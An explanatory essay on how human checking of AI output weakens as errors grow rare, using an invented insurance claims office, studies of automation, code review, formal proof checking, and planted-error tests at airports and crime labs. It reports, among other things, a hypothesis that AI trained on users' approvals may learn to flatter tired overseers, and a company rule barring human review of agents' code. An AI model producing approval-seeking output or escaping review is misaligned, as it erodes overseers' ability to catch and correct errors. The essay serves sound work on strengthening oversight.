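# Keeping people able to check AI work when errors are rare

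## Why checking gets harder as errors become rare

Human checking of AI output means that a person judges whether the output is right and has the power to correct or stop it. Researchers and lawmakers usually call this human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise it to their customers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also warn that a poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

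A checker who works with a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 rarely sees an error. Over time, the checker may pay less attention, try less hard and forget how to do the underlying work, while the organisation still counts every approval as a check. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain even if people never tired or forgot anything.

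### A claims office with one error in 1,000

In this invented example, an insurance office issues 10,000 claims decisions a month. An AI system drafts each decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, with reasons. Before anyone checks the drafts, one in 1,000 is wrong, which is the error rate (p). A wrong draft might, for example, refuse a claim for water damage that the policy covers. The office employs five checkers to judge whether drafts are right. They catch 60% of the wrong drafts they check (their detection rate, d) and flag 1% of the correct drafts they check as wrong (their false alarm rate). An escaped error is a wrong decision that goes out to the customer because nobody checked it or because the checker missed it.

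Suppose the five checkers review all 10,000 of the month's drafts, ten of which are wrong. They catch six of these and miss four. They also flag 1% of the 9,990 correct drafts, or about 100. That makes about 106 flags, of which six are correct. Whoever reviews the flags will find that the AI was right about 17 times out of 18, and will tell the checkers so.

This can happen even if the checkers do nothing wrong. In the table, their detection rate and false alarm rate stay fixed, and only the quality of the AI changes.

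| Error rate | Wrong drafts a month | Caught | Correct drafts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |

Checking everything is also expensive. Each checker would read 2,000 drafts a month, at roughly five minutes each, to find two wrong ones. An office that trusts its AI will eventually question this expense, and a natural way to save money is to check only 200 of the 10,000 drafts each month. The checking rate (f), the share of outputs that a person checks, is then 2%. If the office picks the drafts by chance, these are random checks, and it can use the results to draw conclusions about all 10,000 decisions.

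The team's 200 drafts a month contain on average 0.2 wrong ones. Checkers catch 60% of those, or 0.12 a month, so the whole team finds a real error about once in eight months. It raises about 17 false alarms in the same period. An individual checker, reading 40 drafts a month, catches a real error about once in three and a half years, which is too seldom to keep the skill in practice.

A manager also can't judge checkers by how many errors they catch. If the team catches 60% of the errors in the work it checks, there is about a 24% chance that it will catch none in a whole year. If its detection rate has halved to 30% without anyone noticing, the chance is 49%, so a year without a catch is compatible with either rate. Even when the team checks everything, the number of catches is hard to interpret, since six a month could mean ten errors and a detection rate of 60%, or 20 errors and a rate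 of 30%. These rates are given in the example, but a manager in a real office would know only what the team had flagged.

The number of errors that reach customers each month is the number of decisions times p × (1 − f × d). If the office checks every decision, four errors a month reach customers. If it checks 200, the figure is 9.88, compared with ten if it checks none. The office can slowly learn something about the AI from random checks on this scale, but they do little to protect customers.

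Rarer errors matter less per decision, but good AI also invites more use. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, gives the case of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The paper also argues that checking highly accurate output can take more effort, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The table above is therefore probably too optimistic, since the 60% may fall as the AI improves.

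### Seeing the error and being willing to flag it

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates two reasons a detection rate can fall. A person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, may drop. Or their criterion, which is how much evidence of an error they need before reporting one, may rise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to people who look for errors in AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where they call the criterion response bias.

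We can picture each draft as giving the checker an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong drafts tend to give stronger impressions than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and it increases when the checker knows the policies better. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the checker flags a draft. Moving it trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without making the checker any better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones.

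*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulas for this in a design for testing people who work with AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test commercially, but the formulas are textbook ones. Sensitivity is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the claims office that is 0.25 − (−2.33), or about 2.6. Checkers with the same sensitivity are equally good at telling right from wrong, but their results also depend on their criterion. Those who flag on weaker evidence could catch nine of the ten errors but would raise about 970 false alarms a month, while those who demand stronger evidence could cut the false alarms to ten but would catch only three errors.

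Where should the criterion sit? Peh and colleagues give the threshold that yields the best result on average:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{V_{CR}+C_{FA}}{V_H+C_M}$$

Here β* is the likelihood ratio at which the checker should flag a draft, meaning the evidence must be at least β* times as likely if the draft is wrong as if it is right. V<sub>CR</sub> is the value of passing a correct draft, V<sub>H</sub> is the value of catching a wrong one, C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, and C<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a miss. The first fraction is 19 at an error rate of 1 in 20 and 999 at 1 in 1,000. If the stakes stay the same, the best threshold becomes about 53 times as high. A checker who becomes less willing to flag drafts as the AI improves may therefore be responding sensibly to the odds, and telling that checker to be more vigilant doesn't address the reason for the change.

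Whether the result is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does. Under the bell-curve assumption, the office's checkers flag a draft when the evidence is at least about 14.5 times as likely for a wrong draft as for a right one. That is the best policy if a missed error does about 70 times as much harm as a false alarm. If missing a wrongly refused claim does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the checkers are letting too many drafts through, however skilled they are.

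Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. Someone who approves every draft unread is right 99.9% of the time, while the five checkers, with their 100 false alarms, are right 99.0% and look worse. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies of AI assistance tend to report accuracy, or how often people agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether the tool's design has shifted its user's threshold.

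### Four losses

The worry that reliable automation undermines the people who supervise it is more than 40 years old. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for the automation to fail. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the work without the routine part that used to keep them fit for it. The paper argues from other people's studies, and it groups together several kinds of decline that organisations do better to separate, because they call for different remedies.

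A checker's attention can lapse within a single session. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research, wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. That figure doesn't transfer directly to claims, because a draft decision always gives the checker something to read. Her observation about written logs fits better. Plants sometimes made operators keep logs to force them to look at the instruments, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

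An alert checker may still decide not to look hard. Finding the policy and working through the claim takes effort, and in the office that checks 200 drafts, each checker would find an error this way only about once in three and a half years. Bainbridge thought such a job was one of the worst, both very boring and very responsible. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which suggests that the operators were still interested in doing the work but not in watching a machine do it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes classic flight-simulator studies in which the automation was wrong and professional pilots could have checked information that would have exposed the error. It reports an error rate of around 55%.

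Over months, people who only check work also lose their skill at doing it. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may become an inexperienced one, and that people recall knowledge less readily the less often they use it. This is now called deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the gradual loss of a skill that a person once had, and notes that each decision to hand work to the AI may be reasonable. In the claims office, it affects someone who settled claims for ten years and has only read drafts since. The remedy, in principle, is simply to bring back the practice that the AI displaced.

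That person's successor may never have learned the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She thought classroom teaching alone would not fill the gap, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. When the five checkers retire, the office may recruit people who have never settled a claim without AI. These recruits would have to learn the skill from scratch rather than refresh it, and a shortage may not show for years.

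To a manager, all four look the same because each leads to fewer catches, but they need different remedies. Shorter sessions won't help a checker who never learned how exclusions work, and a bonus for catches won't keep a tired checker attentive for a fourth hour. Bainbridge ended her discussion of training by calling it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. Few organizations budget for training that way. One part of her problem doesn't apply to the claims office, because nobody there has to take over a running process within seconds and a checker who is unsure can stop and read.

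### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They summarize the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper that argues from other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own.

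The argument is that the more an agent does, the fewer chances its user has to look for evidence, doubt a conclusion or build up knowledge of the task. The user mostly approves requests, and soon stops reading them closely. Users start to treat fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and programmers assume that code which passes its tests is correct. Relying on these shortcuts gives them even less practice at judging the work. Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the next system on them, that system may come to produce whatever tired people approve most easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. They present this as a possibility, and argue for it mostly by analogy with flattery in chatbots, which users are known to prefer.

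One objection is that the effects are real but modest, and that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, an organisation that redesigns its work around today's findings is addressing a temporary problem.

The evidence that relying on automation leaves people worse off when it fails or is taken away is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the field evidence that AI leaves people less capable without it. It finds one contested observational study (of colonoscopy), a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational results, against a large body of contrary findings from earlier technologies. In older research on automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But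 No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), relies on a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which they concede lacked real operators in complex real-world settings. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off in data from trained professionals in a simulated nuclear plant. Wickens and colleagues reasonably object that a valve in the plant failed in that simulation, not the automated assistant, but they still call the evidence from complex simulations ambiguous.

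Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing first that the comparison with search engines fails, because a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. This argument is persuasive for agents but much less so for the claims office, where the checker evaluates a finished document. They also point to a growing number of self-reports of fading attention and to brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence is weak because the self-reports include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, and writing an essay is a different task from checking one.

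Their last answer, the best of the three, is that AI capabilities are growing faster than people can adapt or researchers can study them. The claims office case supports this answer with a further reason, which they do not use. People learned how far to trust search engines by running into bad results often and with little harm. A checker who reads 40 drafts a month comes across a wrong one about once in two years, and misses four in ten of those. Such a checker may well adapt, but only by getting used to approving drafts, because everything in the daily work reinforces that habit.

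## Deciding what people should still check

When checkers rarely find an error, an office might reasonably ask why it pays for the checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, is mainly about measuring the time that AI saves, but it includes a simple model of how rare errors must be before looking for them costs more than it saves.

### A threshold for checking

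The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the checker needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes of reading is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

This formula, the detection curve, comes from naval search theory of the 1940s and describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where to look. If κ is five minutes, a reader finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten, so the second five minutes add much less than the first.

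An error that the checker catches costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes, and often somebody else has to spend them. Now take a very short look at a draft, t minutes long. It turns up an error with a probability of about p × t/κ, and each error it turns up saves c − R minutes. The look is worth its t minutes only if the error rate is above

$$p^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

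In the paper's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. By this reckoning, people should check an AI only if it is wrong more often than that.

Above the threshold, the best plan is to read each draft for κ ln(p/p†) minutes. With these costs, that is about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong one time in ten and about four if it is wrong one time in 50. In both cases the checker should stop once the chance that the draft holds an undiscovered error falls to 0.85%, because after that another minute of reading costs more than it saves. The better AI therefore makes the work faster, but 0.85% of the finished work is still wrong. Customers see fewer errors only once the AI is so good that checking stops.

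This result depends on the exact shape of the curve. Lijo found that with other curves, the share of errors that escape drifts as the AI improves. If checkers stop reading at the first error they find, a better AI even lets slightly more through (0.60% of drafts at an error rate of 30%, and 0.84% at 2%). With any curve, people who believe errors are rarer will check less, which wastes a lot of time if they are mistaken. Suppose checkers think errors are ten times rarer than they are, with an AI bad enough that they still check something. They save about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If they think errors are ten times more common than they are, they lose only about seven minutes, so an office that is unsure of its error rate should guess high.

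The paper's one experiment used AI reviewers, so it isn't direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs of nine figures, some with one planted error. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one condition, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions said 3% did. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. The experiment couldn't test the result that work gets faster but not cleaner, because looking up all nine figures in a brief caught every planted error.

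### The sum for the claims office

In the claims office, p is 0.001. If a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error, κ/p is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. At 60 dollars an hour, that time costs 5,000 dollars, so checking every decision is worthwhile only if an escaped error costs over 5,000 dollars more than a caught one.

Even this estimate favors checking, because 83 hours is only the point at which a glance becomes worthwhile. At five minutes a draft, checking everything takes 833 hours a month, or 139 for each of the six errors caught. The model also leaves out false alarms. If each of the office's 100 false alarms a month takes half an hour to settle, the time per caught error rises to about 147 hours.

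A mistake on a claim for a cracked windscreen rarely costs that much. Wrongly refusing a claim for a flooded house might, but the customer bears most of that cost, so an office that counts only its own staff's time will miss it.

The office can also make errors easier to find. If each draft links its reasons to the policy clause and photograph they rest on, and this cuts the average search from five minutes to one, the break-even point falls from 83 hours to 17. In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find reduces the number that reach the customer, which a more accurate AI can't do until checking stops altogether.

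### What the model leaves out

On these figures the office should stop reading most of its drafts, but the calculation treats p and κ as fixed, when both depend on people continuing to check.

A real office can estimate p only from random checks, and the model leaves out the value of what the office learns from them. Lijo does point out that somebody has to establish the error rate first, which in the paper's example takes about 350 checked drafts with no errors. But AI systems change after that. If a supplier updates its model in March and the error rate on storm claims rises to one in 50, an office that stopped checking in January will learn of it only from complaints.

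κ is likely to rise as checkers lose their skill. If it rises from five minutes to ten, an error must waste 167 hours, twice as many as before, for checking to be worthwhile. The formula then justifies even less checking. Each reduction is correct by the formula, but together the reductions leave the office with nobody who can check.

The model also assigns a separate value to each caught error, but AI errors often share a cause. A checker who discovers that the AI misreads the flood exclusion has found the source of every such error, including those in letters already sent, so this catch may be worth far more than c − R.

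These are good reasons to keep some random checks where the model would have none. They don't justify reading all 10,000 drafts.

### Could machines take over the checking?

A more radical view is that the office needn't worry about its people losing the skill, because machines will do the checking. The best case for this comes from mathematics, where software checks every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using Lean, the proof-checking language that most mathematicians prefer.

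*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. No group of referees could read that much quickly, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced versions of many of the proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Machine checking can also find errors that people missed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages.

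A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. A two-line Lean version that looks right also allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but won't accept any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

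Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with code for one of its corollaries. An expert can usually compare a paper's theorem with the Lean statement quickly, but the statement Axiom proved rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked an important group of them.

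Neither these points nor the Xena post gives a reason to doubt the proofs. With formal checking, people have to read only a proof's statement and definitions instead of the whole proof, which is a large gain. But they still have to know the mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's later manuscripts as a form of "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

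Claims decisions are a long way from this. A program can confirm that the policy was in force on the day and that the payment is within the limit, but it can't prove that "gradual seepage" describes the stain on a customer's ceiling. Even for limits and dates, somebody who knows the policy has to judge whether the coded rule matches it.

Automated software tests leave the same gap. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected, so it can't catch a mistake in that expectation. If an AI misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may well pass.

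Some companies are content to have no human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some people in the dispute want humans to approve every change, while others want them to review only selected concerns.

AI reviewers can at least read the code or the claim itself, and they don't get bored. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. It failed when it didn't look, and a warning didn't prevent this. When the instructions added that the drafter's track record was unverified, the reviewer called it unverified in 26 of 40 reviews and then looked up nothing. An office that relies on AI reviewers therefore has to test them much as it tests people. It also has a reason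 to keep some of each, since people and models tend to make different mistakes.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

The most persuasive evidence for letting people stop checking AI work comes from a company where they partly stopped. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer called in June 2025 for twice as many code changes per engineer. By April 2026, changes per developer had risen 2.09 times, and AI had written about 90% of them.

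Human review didn't keep up. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review went from about 19% of changes to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human comments had been stopping many serious errors, one would expect some sign of it after the share of changes with comments nearly halved.

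But somebody has to notice an error before anyone can revert it, so the revert rate, like the number of catches, can stay flat while errors increase and people notice a smaller share of them. This is plausible in a company where people read less of the code. He and his colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses some defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They treat their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, and don't rule out a slower one. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

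In the claims office, the closest equivalent to a revert is an appeal. A customer who was overpaid by 400 dollars won't appeal, and neither will one who believes a confident but wrong letter of refusal. The manager would be wrong to find a flat appeal rate reassuring, because it misses both kinds of error.

Human review is declining at other companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 code changes a quarter, finds that people typically review AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half since early 2024, including on changes with no sign of AI use. He and colleagues advise companies to keep track of the code that people no longer read and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, which changes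 skip review will depend on how long the queue is.

### Sorting the outputs

To decide whether people should still check a kind of output, an organisation can ask how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo the error and how easily a checker could find it.

1. Divide the outputs into kinds with similar stakes. Use facts that the AI doesn't produce, such as the amount on the customer's claim form, wherever possible. Otherwise a large claim that the AI misreads as a small one will land in the wrong group.
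2. For each kind, estimate what an escaped error costs, including the customer's share, and subtract what a caught one costs.
3. Ask whether anyone could undo the error, and who would notice it in time. If the harm would be severe and permanent, people check every output of that kind, whatever the averages suggest.
4. Give a program every part of the check that follows a clear written rule. Someone who knows the work reads the coded rule, and reads it again when the policy changes.
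5. For the rest, multiply the error rate by the detection rate and by the extra cost of an escaped error in minutes. If the result is more than the minutes a check takes, people check every output of that kind. If it is less, they check a random sample.
6. Keep some random checks on everything, including what a program has passed, and repeat the sorting when the AI or the policy changes.

Suppose that 500 of the office's 10,000 monthly decisions are refusals, and that four of the ten errors are among them. Reading every refusal takes 42 hours a month and catches 2.4 errors on average, or about 17 hours per error caught. Reading the other 9,500 drafts would take 792 hours and catch 3.6 errors on average, or 220 hours per error caught. If missing a wrong refusal adds 50 hours of work compared with catching it, and missing any other error adds 20, the office should read all the refusals and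 sample the rest.

| Kind of work | If an error escapes | Can anyone undo it? | How easy is it to check? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, limits and sums in every decision | Wrong amount, often small | Usually, once someone notices | A program can apply the rule | Machine, with a person reading the rule |
| Small payments | The office loses a little | Rarely, because few customers report it | About five minutes' reading | People, by random sample |
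| Refusals | The customer bears the loss | Only if the customer appeals | About five minutes' reading | People, every time |
| Very large payments | The office loses a lot | With difficulty, once the money is spent | May need a second expert | People, every time |

When an AI system carries out several steps in a row, the office also has to choose when people check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks during a task to minimise the total time, including the time spent redoing work after an error. In a study with 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The agents in the study often made errors, so an office whose AI errs once in 1,000 times shouldn't expect to save much time this way. It still has a reason to check partway through, because some steps are hard to undo. Any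 check of a refusal should happen before the letter goes out, and any check of a large payment should happen before the money leaves the account.

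## Measuring whether checkers can still find errors

The claims office example assumes a detection rate of 60%. A real manager would have to measure it. Real catches are too rare to estimate it from, so the easiest way is to ask the checkers how well they are doing.

### Why asking is not enough

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared how well people checked an AI's work with how well they thought they had. They gave each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks, for which an AI agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed some automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee the code was correct.

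Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Rarity can't explain the misses, since four of every six tasks contained an error.

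In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the one check that the study required, but often those extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they didn't recognise it. Similarly, a log of the documents that a claims checker opens wouldn't show whether the checker looked for the right thing.

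Time spent on a task was a better guide than confidence to whether a participant had fixed the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so requiring a minimum reading time wouldn't necessarily help people catch more defects. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager can therefore take it seriously when someone says they rushed a task, but can't use these ratings to rank the team.

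Seeing an error may sharpen people's checking only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and two more successes would have tripled the rate. If it holds, seeing one error would do little to help checkers in the claims office catch the next, since about 1,000 correct drafts come in between.

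Better tools can make self-reports even less useful. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Staff surveyed after getting such a display might well say that checking had improved, even if their accuracy had barely changed.

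The manager needs cases where somebody already knows the answer. A planted error is a known error that an organisation puts among the outputs to see whether the checker catches it. Other fields call it a canary, a sentinel, a probe or a catch trial. Airports and forensic laboratories have used the method long enough to learn its problems.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports test their security screeners with threat image projection, a system that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags that screeners inspect. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added an item. If it did, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added image. If it didn't, staff search the bag. The system records each added item as caught or missed, and European Union rules require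 extra training for screeners whose scores fall too low. Airports also hope that the added threats keep screeners alert, but that is a separate question from whether the scores measure anything.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares four years of scores from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected items, with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests. In these tests, people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. For a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching the covert item were nearly 1.5 times as high. The scores are therefore some evidence of how well screeners detect real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Planted errors therefore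 seem more useful for comparing people or years than for estimating the true detection rate.

One likely reason is that many projected items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the pictures and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse, or an object that passed through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% when the system had put the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when the item was in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such oddities may get better at detecting projected items without getting better at detecting real weapons.

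Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing whole pictures in advance, each showing both the bag and the weapon, so that experts can remove the unconvincing ones. This works only where the screener can't see that the real bag is different from the one in the picture. The claims office doesn't have this problem, because its checkers see only documents and it can prepare and inspect the whole file beforehand.

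Planted errors also become less useful as a measure over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its stored images a year, but scores still rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had come to recognize the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart by score. Dividing the staff roughly into stronger and weaker groups took 93 projected items per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

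They couldn't measure false alarms because screeners also reject bags for reasons such as too much liquid, and the system counted only the rejections, not the reasons for them. The claims office can avoid this problem by making checkers give a reason for every flag.

### Mock cases in the crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) described this as the practice in every American crime laboratory. Since September 2015, the center has mixed mock cases with real ones, and its analysts don't know which are which. It announced in 2016 that it was extending this blind testing to more sections.

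*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory tests its analysts with mock cases that look real. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, invents a suspect and an offence, obtains a genuine police case number and delivers the evidence to the police property room. It requests the analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The division tells the officer about each mock case, so that the officer doesn't give it away by sounding puzzled when an analyst asks a question. The target is 5% of each section's casework, which came to about 70 mock cases a month in 2018.

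The division also has to keep invented evidence out of real investigations. Staff volunteers supply the fingerprints under false names, and their prints are stored in the local database under the same names. The mock fingerprint cases are always burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searches prints from such crimes only in the local database.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51 of them. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a mock case and explaining how they knew, and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This made analysts very alert to the tests, which is a drawback, but their explanations showed the quality division what to fix. (Rewarding someone for recognising a test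 is different from paying for the error in it, which raises its own problems.)

Announced tests are easier to run than blind ones, but *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* gives two reasons why they overstate how well laboratories normally perform. Staff may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they would analyse a real sample once. Some laboratories reportedly stop their other work to concentrate on the test. For *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), researchers sent both announced and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the blind samples, although the researchers had serious difficulty carrying out the blind part.

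Blind tests also cover the steps around the expert's judgement. In one Houston drug case, the submission form had a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it and went ahead with the drug analysis, after which the fingerprint work could no longer be done. The laboratory now has a third person check whether the box is ticked. A vendor's test of drug identification probably would not have included that form.

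In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), a laboratory judged all 901 completed cases satisfactory, but that result depends on what counts as satisfactory. Examiners in these cases decide whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. Over five and a half years of mock cases, they never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. However, they reported "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 determinations with a known answer (40%), and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns.

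The laboratory had deliberately made many of the comparisons hard, and it accepts "inconclusive" where the evidence is poor, which is reasonable for a damaged bullet. The equivalent in the claims office is "refer to a supervisor". If a referral counts as a pass, a checker who refers every difficult draft will have a perfect record. The office should therefore report the shares of planted errors that checkers caught, missed and referred.

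Houston's laboratory has also tested its second opinions. A second firearms examiner can normally see the first one's conclusion, but the laboratory hid it in 40 cases, and the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of them. In the mock firearms cases from 2018 to mid-2021, the second examiner usually knew the first one's conclusion, and only one disagreement was recorded. The comparison is rough because managers chose the 40 cases. An office that relies on a second examiner should find out how often the two disagree when neither can see the other's conclusion.

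### How to plant errors in the claims office

1. Give the job to someone who knows claims but doesn't belong to the checking team. Tell the checkers that planted errors exist and what the office will do with the results, but not which drafts they are.
2. List the kinds of error that matter before writing any. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, drew up 62 kinds before planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy and had to go.
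3. Use past errors with the names, dates and amounts changed, and also alter some correct drafts. Past errors are realistic, but somebody noticed every one of them, so they probably include too few of the errors that people overlook. Closed claims make the best raw material, because no customer is waiting for a decision.
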